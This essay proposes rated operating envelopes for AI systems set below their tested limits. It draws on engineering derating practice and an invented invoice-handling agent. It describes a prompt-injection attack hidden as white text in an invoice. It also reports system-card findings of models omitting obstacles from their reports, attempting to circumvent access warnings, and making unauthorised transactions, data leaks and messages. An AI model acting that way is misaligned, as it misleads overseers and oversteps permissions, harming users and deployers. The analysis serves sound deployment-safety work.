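# Publishing Rated Operating Limits for AI Systems Below Their Tested Limits

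## What is a rated operating envelope for an AI system?

A rated operating envelope is a published statement of the conditions in which people may use an AI system. The organisation that deploys the system writes the statement, which specifies what tasks people may give the system, what material it may read, and how far it may act before a person has to approve. The term comes from engineering, where a manufacturer rates a part for a certain load or temperature and buyers keep within the rating.

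An organisation needs an operating envelope after testing, when it has to tell users what they may do with its AI system. Tests on harder and harder cases will usually have shown where the system starts to fail. The organisation could allow use up to the hardest conditions the system passed, set a lower limit, or publish the results and let users judge for themselves. Makers of electronic parts and designers of aircraft and bridges commonly set the lower limit, and the proposal is that organisations putting AI into service should do so too.

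### Tested limit, rated limit and margin

The data sheet for a cheap logic chip shows how such limits work. Texas Instruments' *SN74LVC1G08B-Q1 Automotive Single 2–Input Positive-AND Gate* (2026) gives two tables of limits for a part that outputs a high voltage when both of its inputs are high. The "absolute maximum ratings" table lists a maximum supply voltage of 6.5 volts, while the "recommended operating conditions" table lists a range of 1.1 to 5.5 volts. Within the recommended range, the company commits to figures for the gate's switching speed and output voltages. Between 5.5 and 6.5 volts, Texas Instruments warns in a footnote, the part may survive brief operation but not work fully, and its reliability and lifetime may suffer. Above 6.5 volts, it may be permanently damaged.

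For an AI system, the tested limit is the most demanding condition at which evaluations still showed acceptable performance. The rated limit is the lower limit that users see. The margin is the gap between the two, expressed as a difference or a ratio. For example, if a summarising system passes its tests on documents of up to 200 pages but is rated for 100, the margin is 100 pages, or a factor of two.

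An evaluation here is a structured test of what an AI system does under stated conditions. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes the kind most relevant to a tested limit. Testers define the intended conditions of use, write scenarios that approach and then cross the edge of those conditions, and measure how performance declines along the way. The institute also notes that testers can hardly cover every boundary and that their results may not carry over to situations unlike the ones they tried.

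The chip is an imperfect analogy for an AI system. Its absolute maximum marks the point where damage may begin, not the highest voltage at which the gate still gave right answers, and the data sheet contains no figure for the latter. Nolan, Soltero and Rao (2002), in *Understanding and Interpreting Standard-Logic Data Sheets*, a Texas Instruments guide for customers, report that customers frequently ask for assurance that a part will work outside its specified conditions. They answer that it may "perform flawlessly" there, but that the company does not guarantee it. A rated limit therefore marks the range in which the maker will vouch for the part, and a user who exceeds it without trouble has not shown that the limit is wrong. Publishing two tables also does not guarantee a margin between them. In Texas Instruments' *TPD3F303* (2011), the data sheet for a filter chip, both tables give the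 same top voltage and the same top temperature.

The logic chip's limits also depend on one another. The maximum recommended output current is 4 milliamps at a supply of 1.65 volts and 32 milliamps at 4.5 volts, while the absolute maximum is 50 milliamps regardless of supply voltage. An engineer who applied the 32-milliamp limit at 1.65 volts would run the chip at eight times its recommended current. We speak of an envelope rather than a list of limits because the maker rates combinations of values, and a value that is acceptable in one combination can be out of bounds in another.

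The definition of the tested limit includes the word "acceptable", whose meaning depends on context. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, and notes that the same aircraft will have one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military service. Two organisations with identical test data could therefore arrive at different tested limits, because one can accept an error rate that the other cannot. Setting a tested limit requires a decision about acceptable risk as well as a measurement, even before anyone subtracts a margin.

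### An agent that handles invoices

The example from here on is an invented AI agent that handles the bills a mid-sized company receives from its suppliers by email. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over several steps, for example by sending email or running code. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots because an agent's tools can change things in the world, and its actions sometimes go beyond what anyone intended.

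The company has three settings to choose from on each of three dimensions, arranged here roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Dimension | Least demanding | In between | Most demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs the agent may read | The company's internal ledger | Emails from known suppliers | The open web |
| Autonomy level | Drafts a payment for a person to make | Pays after a person approves | Pays alone |
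| Task | Matches an invoice to an order | Answers a supplier's query | Changes a supplier's bank details |

That makes 27 combinations, though a few mean little because the agent pays nobody when it answers a query. A rated operating envelope for this agent would be a published statement of which combinations the company vouches for. It might allow the agent to read known suppliers' emails and match their invoices, provided that a person approves each payment. These settings come in steps, so any margin on them must too. If tests supported letting the agent pay alone and the company published "pays after a person approves", the margin would be one autonomy level, which can't be expressed as a percentage.

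The inputs matter because of prompt injection, which is text that someone has put in material an AI system reads to make it act against its user's wishes. A fraudster might send an invoice with white text on a white background telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks. A clerk would not see this text, but the agent would because it reads the text of the file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists defences against such hidden instructions among the research priorities for agents. Outsiders have few ways to insert text into the internal ledger, but anyone can publish a page on the open web.

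*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people have less opportunity to correct a more autonomous agent's errors, so the agent can complete tasks reliably only if its powers stay within what the model can handle by itself. If the agent only drafts payments, a clerk can notice that one is going to an odd account, but if it pays on its own, the company finds out from the bank statement. The harm from a mistake also depends on the task. A wrong match usually affects one invoice, while wrong bank details misdirect every later payment to that supplier until somebody notices.

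Nobody has tested this agent yet, so it has no tested limit, and any envelope the company published today would be a guess.

### What the developer, the deployer and the user each know

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system into service for users, who may be its own staff or the public. One firm can be both developer and deployer. Users work with or rely on the system without changing it much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines these roles in nearly the same way and adds the affected stakeholder, whom an AI system's decisions affect indirectly. In the example, a model company is the developer, the company with the invoices is the deployer, its accounts clerks are the users, and a supplier waiting to be paid is an affected stakeholder.

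The developer knows how it trained the model, which evaluations it ran and which of them went badly. It publishes some of this in a system card, a report on a model's or product's evaluations, risks and safeguards. It does not know what is in this company's ledger, who the company's suppliers are, or whether the agent has the password to the bank account.

The deployer knows those things, or should. Hsu and colleagues write that a vendor's documents can establish what a product is capable of, but the deploying institution's configuration determines what the agent can reach and do there. The same product poses a different risk with credentials for live systems than it does in a test environment with read-only access. They add that even deploying teams do not always measure the full reach of their own agents.

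The clerk knows the individual case, such as that one supplier really did change banks last spring and that another never bills in round numbers. She normally can't see the test results, and the deployer may not see much more of them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents on the market, found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries it tried to fill in, and only four of the agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations.

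The chip trade divides the work similarly. Texas Instruments tells customers that they are responsible for deciding whether a part suits their purpose and for testing their own designs, but those customers start with two tables of limits. A deployer who buys an agent often starts with much less. The deployer still has to set the envelope, because only it can combine the developer's evidence with the facts of its own set-up.

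### Scores, policies and permissions

A benchmark score records what a system achieved on a fixed set of test tasks. A rated envelope goes further and states what people should rely on the system to do. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, while standards for safety-critical software call for failure rates below one in a billion in critical subsystems. An average score can also hide where the failures are. An invoice agent that scored 95% might fail on one in twenty invoices of every kind, or it might handle domestic invoices perfectly and fail on every one in a foreign currency. These two cases call for different envelopes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as consistent performance of an intended function "under the conditions for which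 it was designed". By that definition, a reliability figure is incomplete without its conditions. Deployers will need scores as evidence for an envelope, but somebody still has to decide which uses those scores support.

A usage policy, like a rated operating envelope, is a published document about what users may do, but its main purpose is to prevent misuse. It forbids people to use a system for things like fraud or writing malicious software. The policy for the invoice agent would rule out forging invoices, but it would not help an honest clerk decide whether the agent can be trusted to look up a supplier's new address on the web.

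Technical permissions, the software settings that determine what a system can do, may be wider than the envelope. The company might give its agent credentials that allow payments, because setting up a second account was a nuisance, but publish an envelope under which the agent only drafts them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that designers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capabilities, so an agent well able to make payments can still be required to ask first. Permissions also drift. Hsu and colleagues describe how an agent's risks shift when its model, tools or credentials change, so a deployment with clear bounds can lose them without anyone deciding that it should. A published envelope doesn't prevent this, but it gives the deployer a written standard for noticing it.

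### The question for deployers

Automated driving already has something close to an envelope, called the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, follows the engineering standard SAE J3016 in defining it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions on surroundings, geography and time of day. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle's makers also have to show that it drives safely within these conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, perhaps by handing control back to a driver. If they cannot show this, they may have to narrow the conditions. An ODD describes where a system should work, but it need not contain a margin, so a reader cannot tell from it how close those conditions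 are to ones in which the system would fail.

No settled equivalent exists for AI in general. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that nobody has extended ODDs from vehicles to a wider class of AI systems, and proposes to do so. Hsu and colleagues, writing about finance in September 2026, found no published standard for stating, in a form others could test, what a deployed agent may do, how autonomously, and in what context.

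A deployer who wants to publish limits therefore has to choose both their form and their level, and people disagree about whether the level should be lower than the system's own tests support. The case for setting it lower is that this leaves some room for inputs the tests did not include. No set of tests contains everything that users will bring, and the National Academies warn that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. The case against is that a general-purpose model has no equivalent of supply voltage, so it may fail in ways that nobody measured. A cautious limit on what was measured would then prevent users from doing real work, while offering an assurance that the tests cannot support.

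## How do other engineering fields set limits below the point of failure?

Engineers usually test samples before publishing a limit, either until something breaks or for a fixed time under a harsher load than users will apply. They then publish a figure below the tested one. Fields differ mainly in how they choose the gap between the two figures. Some apply a round number they have used for decades, while others calculate the gap from the scatter in their test results or from a list of known errors.

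### Capacitors and transistors in spacecraft

A failed part in orbit usually can't be replaced, so spacecraft designers run electronic parts below the manufacturer's maximum ratings, a practice called derating. The European space standard, ECSS's *Space product assurance Derating* (2021), sets a "load ratio" for each kind of part, which is the percentage of the manufacturer's rating that designers may use.

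For the agency's most demanding missions, NASA's *Instructions for EEE Parts Selection, Screening, Qualification, and Derating* (2003) limits ceramic capacitors, small parts that store charge between thin ceramic layers, to well below the voltage at which they are tested. Testers hold 22 or 44 capacitors at their maximum operating temperature and twice their rated voltage for 2,000 hours, and none may fail. Designers may then apply at most 60% of the rated voltage, in surroundings no hotter than 110 °C. A 100-volt capacitor is therefore tested at 200 volts for twelve weeks but used at no more than 60 volts, a ratio of 3.3 between test and use. Solid tantalum capacitors are tested only at their rated voltage, but their limits are lower, at 50% of that voltage at 70 °C and 30% at 110 °C.

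For bipolar transistors, including power transistors, ECSS allows 75% of the rated voltage and current and 65% of the rated power. The hottest point inside the transistor must also stay below 110 °C, or 40 °C below its rated maximum if that is lower. The standard allows a smaller temperature margin when there is better evidence. Designers may go to 125 °C if the part's rated maximum is at least 150 °C and a formal evaluation programme has shown that it will last the mission. For radio-frequency transistors with reliability data, the standard sets the operating limit directly from the tested limit. Designers must keep the input power at least 2 decibels below the highest level at which tests showed no drift, which is about 63% of that level.

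A modest cut in voltage can lengthen a capacitor's life considerably. Liu (2014), in *A General Reliability Model for Ni-BaTiO3-Based Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors*, gives the formula that the industry has long used to compare a capacitor's life under two sets of conditions:

t₁ / t₂ = (V₂ / V₁)ⁿ × exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here t is the time to failure, V the voltage, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. Experimenters measure the other two numbers, n and the activation energy Eₐ, and find that n averages about 3. At that value, running a capacitor at 60% of its rated voltage instead of the full rated voltage multiplies its life by (1/0.6)³, or about 4.6. Going from twice the rated voltage, as in NASA's test, down to 60% multiplies it by about 37, so 2,000 hours in the test correspond to more than eight years of use at the same temperature. A capacitor in cooler surroundings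 lasts even longer, because life also rises exponentially as temperature falls.

An old US military capacitor specification, *MIL-C-25/6E*, implies an even steeper gain. It lists a life expectancy of 8,800 hours at the permitted voltage and 44,000 hours at 70% of that voltage, which corresponds to an n of about 4.5. This fivefold gain is a rough figure, because the specification describes its permitted voltages as the suppliers' best estimate from incomplete data.

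The formula fit capacitors with precious-metal electrodes well, but Liu reports that newer parts with nickel electrodes do not always follow it. Some break down suddenly and follow the formula, while others degrade slowly and follow a different law. Of 24 commercial types Liu lists, 11 failed a 1,000-hour test at 125 °C and twice the rated voltage. Extrapolating from a harsh test to ordinary use assumes that parts fail in the same way in both.

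The percentages are partly convention. NASA's *EEE Parts Derating* suggests 60% of rated voltage for capacitors in general, while a table from NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, ranges from 55% to 70% depending on the type. For semiconductors, NASA suggests 50% of rated power, while the European standard (ECSS) allows 65% for a bipolar transistor. According to NASA, fixing such numbers in advance spares designers a long reliability calculation for every part. ECSS warns that too much derating leads to oversized parts, with extra cost, volume and weight.

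Space agencies also differ on whether derating can make up for a part's weakness. The European standard forbids designers from using derating to justify treating a part as higher quality than it is. NASA now has an agency-wide standard that builds on the 2003 instructions (Majewicz, 2025, *NASA-STD-8739.11 Tutorial Overview*). Under this standard, a batch of ceramic capacitors that fails its life test may still fly at reduced voltage if analysis shows an acceptable failure rate and useful life (Teverovsky, 2025, *NASA-STD-8739.11 Tutorial Section C1. Capacitors*). NASA will therefore sometimes accept a margin and an analysis in place of a passed test, while Europe requires the margin in addition to the test.

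### Aircraft structures and speeds

The best-known safety factor in aviation is 1.5. Part 25 of the US federal aviation regulations, which covers large aeroplanes, defines the limit load as the greatest load that designers expect in service. For a large airliner in a pull-up, this is typically 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. Designers multiply the limit load by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which is 3.75 times the weight in this example. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

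Aircraft manufacturers usually check that wings can withstand 150% of limit load, the highest load expected in service, by bending the wings of a full-size airframe with hydraulic jacks. Boeing's 777 test wing broke at 154% in 1995. Airbus's A380 wing broke slightly short of 150% in 2006, and Airbus reinforced it. The published manoeuvring limit remains the limit load, so pilots stay within two-thirds of the load the structure had to withstand.

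Speed limits for small aeroplanes are simpler to calculate. Until the United States rewrote its rules for these aircraft in 2017, the never-exceed speed could be at most 90% of the lower of two speeds: the highest speed that test pilots had shown to be free of dangerous vibration, and the dive speed for which the designer had calculated the structure's strength. If both were 200 knots, the never-exceed speed could be at most 180 knots, and the top of the normal operating range could be at most 89% of that, or about 160 knots. Air pressure on the wings rises with the square of speed, so flying 10% slower than the test pilots did reduces it by 19%.

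For airliners, regulators use an imagined accident to set the gap between the design cruising speed and the higher design dive speed. The designer assumes that an aircraft flying at its design cruising speed is upset, descends for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, and is then pulled out gently by the pilot. The design dive speed must be at least the speed the aircraft reaches. The gap must also allow for gusts, instrument errors and differences between airframes. At high altitude it must be at least 0.07 times the speed of sound, or 0.05 if a detailed analysis supports the smaller figure. The maximum speed that pilots may deliberately fly can be no higher than the design cruising speed. Unlike the factor of 1.5, this margin is based on a specific scenario, so an engineer who disagrees with it can dispute the 20 seconds or the 7.5 degrees.

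### A-basis and B-basis strength values

To design a wing for 1.5 times its limit load, engineers need to know how strong the metal is. Samples of the same alloy break at different loads, and if engineers used the average, about half of the metal would be weaker than they assumed. Aircraft engineers therefore use one of two lower values. At least 99% of the material should meet or exceed the A-basis value, and at least 90% should meet or exceed the B-basis value, with 95% confidence in each case. This means that if engineers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the values they calculated would be low enough to meet the 99% or 90% requirement.

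Part 25 bases the choice between the two values on what would happen if a member broke. Designers use the 99% value where one member carries the load alone and its failure would destroy the component's integrity. They may use the 90% value where neighbouring members would take over the load.

If strengths follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the formula is:

design value = mean − k × standard deviation

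The multiplier k depends on the share of the population, the confidence level and the number of samples. Suppose a laboratory breaks samples of an alloy and finds a mean strength of 500 megapascals and a standard deviation of 15 megapascals.

| Samples tested | k for B-basis | B-basis value (MPa) | k for A-basis | A-basis value (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.355 | 465 | 3.981 | 440 |
| 30 | 1.777 | 473 | 3.064 | 454 |
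| 100 | 1.527 | 477 | 2.684 | 460 |
| Unlimited | 1.282 | 481 | 2.326 | 465 |

The alloy is the same in every row. With ten samples, the laboratory has to publish an A-basis value 60 megapascals below the mean, and with a hundred it can publish one 40 below. With unlimited samples the gap would still be 35, because the metal itself varies. The other 25 megapascals in the first row allow for the uncertainty of testing only ten samples, and more testing can recover most of them.

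The formula assumes that strengths follow a bell curve, which is hardest to check in the weak tail, where it matters most. Engineers who do not trust this assumption can use the weakest sample as the design value, but they then need many more samples. The chance that all n samples come from the strongest 99% of the material is 0.99 to the power n, which falls below 5% only at n = 299. The 90% value requires 29 samples. By the same reasoning, if 44 out of 44 parts survive NASA's capacitor test, testers can be 95% confident that at least 93% of such parts would survive it. With 22 out of 22, the figure is 87%. The test supports a stronger conclusion about flight only because its voltage is much higher than the voltage in use.

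These margins combine. If a designer sizes a part made of the invented alloy so that the ultimate load produces a stress equal to the A-basis value of 460 megapascals, the limit load, the highest expected in service, produces a stress of 307 megapascals. That is about 61% of the alloy's average strength.

### Nested limits in a nuclear plant

US nuclear regulations require several limits on the same quantity, one inside another. A safety limit protects a physical barrier that guards against the release of radioactivity, and the operator must shut the reactor down if the plant exceeds it. Automatic devices must act at a lower setting, chosen so that they correct the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors give typical figures for cooling water pressure, in pounds per square inch above atmospheric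 pressure.

| Level | Pressure (psi) |
|---|---|
| Test of the system before first operation | about 3,100 |
| Safety limit | 2,735 |
| Safety valves open | 2,485 |
| Automatic shutdown setting | 2,385 |
| Normal operation | 2,235 |

The 150 psi between normal operation and the shutdown setting leaves room for the ordinary pressure swings that follow a change in power. If the setting were much lower, those swings would repeatedly shut the reactor down unnecessarily.

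Engineers divide the 350 psi between the shutdown setting and the safety limit at an intermediate pressure called the analytical limit. Their accident calculations assume that the shutdown begins at this pressure. The gap below the analytical limit allows for instrument error, since a sensor may read low, a technician may calibrate it imperfectly, and it may drift before the next calibration. The gap above it allows for the continued rise in pressure during the shutdown and for some error in the calculations.

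Because each gap has a stated purpose, engineers can reduce one when they learn more. US rules used to require operators analysing a loss of cooling water to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power. The extra 2% allowed for instrument error. In 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let operators with more accurate instruments assume a smaller error, and many of them then got permission to raise their power by nearly 2%. If the 2% had been unexplained, operators could not have made this case, because nobody would have known which measurement could make it unnecessary.

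### Fuel-economy labels

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also lowered test results before publishing them on new cars' fuel-economy labels, although these figures are estimates of typical consumption, not safety limits. Laboratories run cars on rollers through fixed driving patterns, and by the early 1980s it was clear that drivers were getting fewer miles per gallon than the labels stated. From the 1985 model year, the EPA reduced every city result by 10% and every highway result by 22%. A car that achieved 30 miles per gallon in the city test and 40 in the highway test was labeled 27 and 31.

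A uniform cut that is right for the average car can be wrong for many others, because fast driving, air conditioning and cold weather do not affect all cars equally. Hybrids in particular tended to fall further short of their laboratory results. In 2006 the EPA adopted a new method that added tests for all three conditions, starting with the 2008 model year. The method took off a further 9.5% for things that no test on rollers reproduces, such as wind, rough roads and underinflated tyres.

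For a transitional period, manufacturers could instead convert their old city results with a formula that the EPA had fitted to the fuller tests:

label = 1 / (0.003259 + 1.1805 / test result)

A car that achieved 30 miles per gallon in the city test now received 23.5 on its label, instead of the 27 it would have received under the old method. The cut was larger for more efficient cars, rising from 20% for a car that achieved 20 miles per gallon to 27% for one that achieved 60. The EPA had introduced the old fixed 10% cut to make labels more accurate, but for two decades the labels had therefore overstated the mileage of the most efficient cars by more than that of other cars.

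The rule for electric car range is similar to the European rule for hot transistors. A manufacturer can multiply the driving range from the basic tests by 0.7, or run the additional tests and use the factor those tests support.

### What the margin is for

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) distinguishes risk and epistemic uncertainty as reasons for having a margin. With risk, engineers know how likely the outcomes are and can calculate the expected harm. With epistemic uncertainty, they know too little to assign those probabilities fully. The paper takes the distinction from the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who describe safety as reducing both.

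Margins partly cover variation that engineers have measured, such as the standard deviation in the strength formula and differences between airframes. More testing will not eliminate this variation, though better manufacturing might.

Better instruments do reduce measurement error, as the nuclear operators with improved meters found. This error affects tests as well as operation. Part of k allows for measuring a population through a small sample, and that part shrinks as samples accumulate.

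Margins also cover wear. A capacitor that works at its rated voltage today may fail in three years, and the 60% limit is largely meant to delay that failure. Wear is hard to test for because designers can't wait ten years for a result. Instead, they apply a harsher load for a shorter time and use a formula to convert the results into an expected lifetime under normal load.

Limits set below the point of failure also allow for uncertainty that nobody has quantified. ECSS writes that derating helps protect parts from unexpected anomalies in use and from variations in circuit-board design. *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson, 2011) lists five things a safety factor is supposed to compensate for: higher loads than the designer foresaw, worse material, an imperfect theory of how the failure happens, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error.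 Engineers can often collect data on loads and materials, but it is much harder to see what data would give the probability of an unknown mechanism.

### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

Many engineers would prefer to calculate the chance of failure directly. They describe the load and the strength as two distributions and work out how often the load will exceed the strength. The European derating standard illustrates its rules with overlapping load and strength curves and a shaded region where parts fail.

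They object to fixed factors because the same factor can correspond to very different risks. Suppose the load on a bracket averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the bracket's strength averages 150. The factor between the averages is 1.5. If strength has a standard deviation of 15 and both quantities follow bell curves, the load will exceed the strength about once in 360 cases. If better manufacturing halves the standard deviation of strength, this falls to about once in 32,000. A designer who knows only the factor cannot tell these two brackets apart, and may add unnecessary weight to the second while leaving the first too weak.

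Doorn and Hansson accept that probabilities are useful for comparing safety measures and deciding which to adopt first. They object that the calculated figure is seldom the real probability of harm, because it leaves out whatever the designer could not model. Suppose that one in a thousand of the better brackets has a crack that halves its strength, and that nobody knows about the cracks. Cracked brackets have an average strength of 75, so nearly all of them will fail under a load of 100. The true failure rate is then about one in a thousand, some thirty times what the designer calculated. With a safety factor of three, a cracked bracket would still have had an average strength of 150, enough to protect against a defect the designer had not thought of.

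The designer cannot tell from this whether to use a factor of 1.5 or 3. If the crack had removed 80% of the strength, a factor of 3 would have failed as well. Decades of aircraft that stayed in one piece are evidence for fixed factors, but that record covers only particular materials, inspection methods and kinds of aircraft. It gives little guidance on what factor to use for a product with no such history.

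Doorn and Hansson conclude that fixed safety factors and probabilistic calculation complement each other, and engineering practice is largely consistent with this. Under the Eurocodes, the European standards for buildings and bridges, designers in a common check multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.5, and divide the strength of concrete by 1.5. These factors are tied to a target probability of failure, about 7 in 100,000 over 50 years for an ordinary building. The standards use this as a notional figure to keep designs consistent, not as a forecast of how many buildings will collapse. Aircraft designers use a statistical value for the strength of the metal and then apply a fixed factor of 1.5. It seems sounder to calculate what the data support and keep a separate allowance for what they leave out, without claiming that the allowance was also calculated.

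### Conditions that make derating work

A percentage of a limit is useful only if someone can measure the load. Instruments measure voltage, pressure and airspeed, so a designer or pilot can tell whether a system is at 60% or 90% of its limit. Fuel economy is harder because no single number describes how demanding a journey is, so the EPA had to replace its fixed percentages with tests of speed, temperature and air conditioning.

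Failure must also become more likely as the load rises, or staying below the limit will not help. Even in the established cases, this is true only over a certain range. An aeroplane, for example, will stall if it flies too slowly. Ceramic capacitors with internal defects can lose their insulation at low voltage, so NASA required extra precautions below 10 volts, including the use of parts rated for at least 100 volts. Teverovsky reports that the newer standard drops that rating requirement.

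Tests have to be repeatable, so that another laboratory with the same kind of sample gets a similar result, and they have to resemble actual use closely enough for the results to apply to it. The old fuel-economy tests were highly repeatable, but drivers still got lower fuel economy than the tests showed. It is unclear whether AI systems meet this condition or the others because, as the National Academies point out, nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs that a learned component may receive.

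Finally, the product in use must be the same as the one engineers tested. ECSS notes that the strength of a part varies between manufacturers and even between batches, and it applies its percentages only to parts that have passed rigorous tests. If a type of part lacks enough experimental data or failure history, ECSS gives no percentage and tells designers to consult a specialist. A change of material can invalidate an established rule. Capacitors with nickel electrodes do the same job as those with precious-metal electrodes, but Liu needed a second law of ageing to predict how long the nickel ones would last.

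## What do AI companies say now about the limits of their systems?

AI companies publish a lot of test data and many restrictions on use, but usually in different documents. The test data are mainly in system cards, and the restrictions are mostly in usage policies, service documentation and help pages. A deployer writing an envelope needs both, because a restriction may be a guess if no test data support it, and users given only test data have to work out for themselves what is safe.

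### The 2019 model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model. Under "intended use", the developer would list the uses and users it had in mind and the uses that were out of scope. They based the out-of-scope entry partly on warning labels for food and toys and partly on data sheets for electronic parts. One of their examples was a limit that a user can check as easily as an engineer can check a supply voltage: "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of one.

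The card also had sections for test results, which developers would break down by conditions that might affect accuracy, such as lighting or the age of the people in a photograph. But the proposal contained no method for setting a limit from those results. A developer who saw accuracy fall on texts of fewer than 100 tokens could publish a limit of 100, add a margin and publish 150, or leave the field blank.

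The template suited models with one task. One worked example in the paper is a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, whose proper uses fit into a few lines. It is much harder to list the proper uses of a model that writes software, reads contracts and answers medical questions.

### What current system cards contain

The largest developers now publish much longer documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and most of those pages are about tests. The section on usage takes up less than a page and refers readers to a separate policy for prohibited uses and the extra requirements for high-risk ones. A few statements in the introduction could serve as limits: the model's knowledge stops at June 2026, it produces only text, and the quality of its text varies by language. The multilingual test scores come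 almost 190 pages later, and a company whose suppliers write in Portuguese has to decide for itself whether they are good enough.

Other findings in the card would also matter to an accounts department. For example, when Mythos 5.1 answered factual questions without looking anything up, it declined less often than its predecessor, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A deployer could turn this into a rule, such as that nobody may ask the invoice agent to give a supplier's address from memory. Anthropic reports the finding as a comparison between models, which helps deployers choose a model but leaves them to write the rule.

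The firmest restrictions in the card concern who may use the model and for which dangerous subjects. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone but blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next versions. Like a usage policy, these restrictions are meant to prevent misuse, so a deployer can't derive an operating envelope from them.

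OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mainly reports test results. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 after an adjustment for length, up from 60.5 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A doctor can see from these scores that the model has improved, but not which clinical tasks a score of 64.7 is high enough for.

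OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has long sections on dangerous capabilities, the threats they pose and the safeguards against them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the card, reports that OpenAI found its two new models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. An invoice agent with this fault might report that it had matched the month's invoices without mentioning three files it could not open. A cautious deployer would have a clerk check the agent's log as well as its summary.

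Google's cards have kept more of the 2019 template. The November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro has a section on intended usage and limitations, which lists the kinds of application the model suits, such as coding and work with long documents. The section also warns that the model may make false statements and sometimes respond slowly, and it refers to a list of prohibited uses. These are loose conditions of use, so general that a user could hardly tell whether a particular task met them.

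### Test results that could support a limit

Some results in system cards come close to what a deployer would need for a rated limit. The best examples are in the GPT-6 Astra card's appendix on "dots", always-on agents that handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI tested whether a dot given one task after another would keep the permissions for each task separate. Every run had a first task, five or ten related tasks, and then a last one. Permissions often changed during a run without the user saying so, and the dot had to infer the change from business records and earlier decisions.

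Dots committed no severe violations but did commit moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. These occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. A deployer willing to accept a moderate violation in 10% of runs could set the tested limit at seven consecutive tasks, including the first and last. It might then publish a rated limit of four tasks, after which the user would have to start the agent afresh. OpenAI reports results for only two lengths, so it is unknown how much protection the three-task margin would add. OpenAI recommends no maximum alongside these figures. It may have seen no need for one, since it describes the moderate violations as things a reasonable user may not strongly object to.

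A limit on running time would have been less useful. In another test, OpenAI gave the model simulated deadlines between four minutes and one year and measured how often it tried to get around a warning, such as a message denying it access. It did so in 17.2% of runs at four minutes, 15.4% at both thirty minutes and four hours, and 15.0% at one year. OpenAI cautions that the one-year setting was unlike the model's training and that the model may have engaged less with the task. Even so, the shortest deadline was no safer than the others. The two tests suggest that a deployer could make the model safer by limiting the number of consecutive tasks but not by limiting the time allowed, which would have been hard to guess without testing.

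OpenAI also tested a limit on autonomy. Its agents come with a confirmation policy, instructions about when they must stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI ran its models in simulated workplaces with and without this policy, using ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to provoke mistakes.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
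|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Overall rate | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut unauthorised transactions by four-fifths in the older model but by little more than a third in the newer one, and it did nothing to stop the newer model from leaking data. The same reduction in autonomy can therefore help one model much less than another, so a deployer cannot assume that a margin will be as effective after an upgrade. The confirmation policy is the closest thing in the card to a rated limit, because it is the default condition of use and OpenAI published figures with and without it. However, OpenAI gives no target rate of unauthorised transactions for the policy, and the 4.3% cannot be compared with everyday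 use because the tests were deliberately hard.

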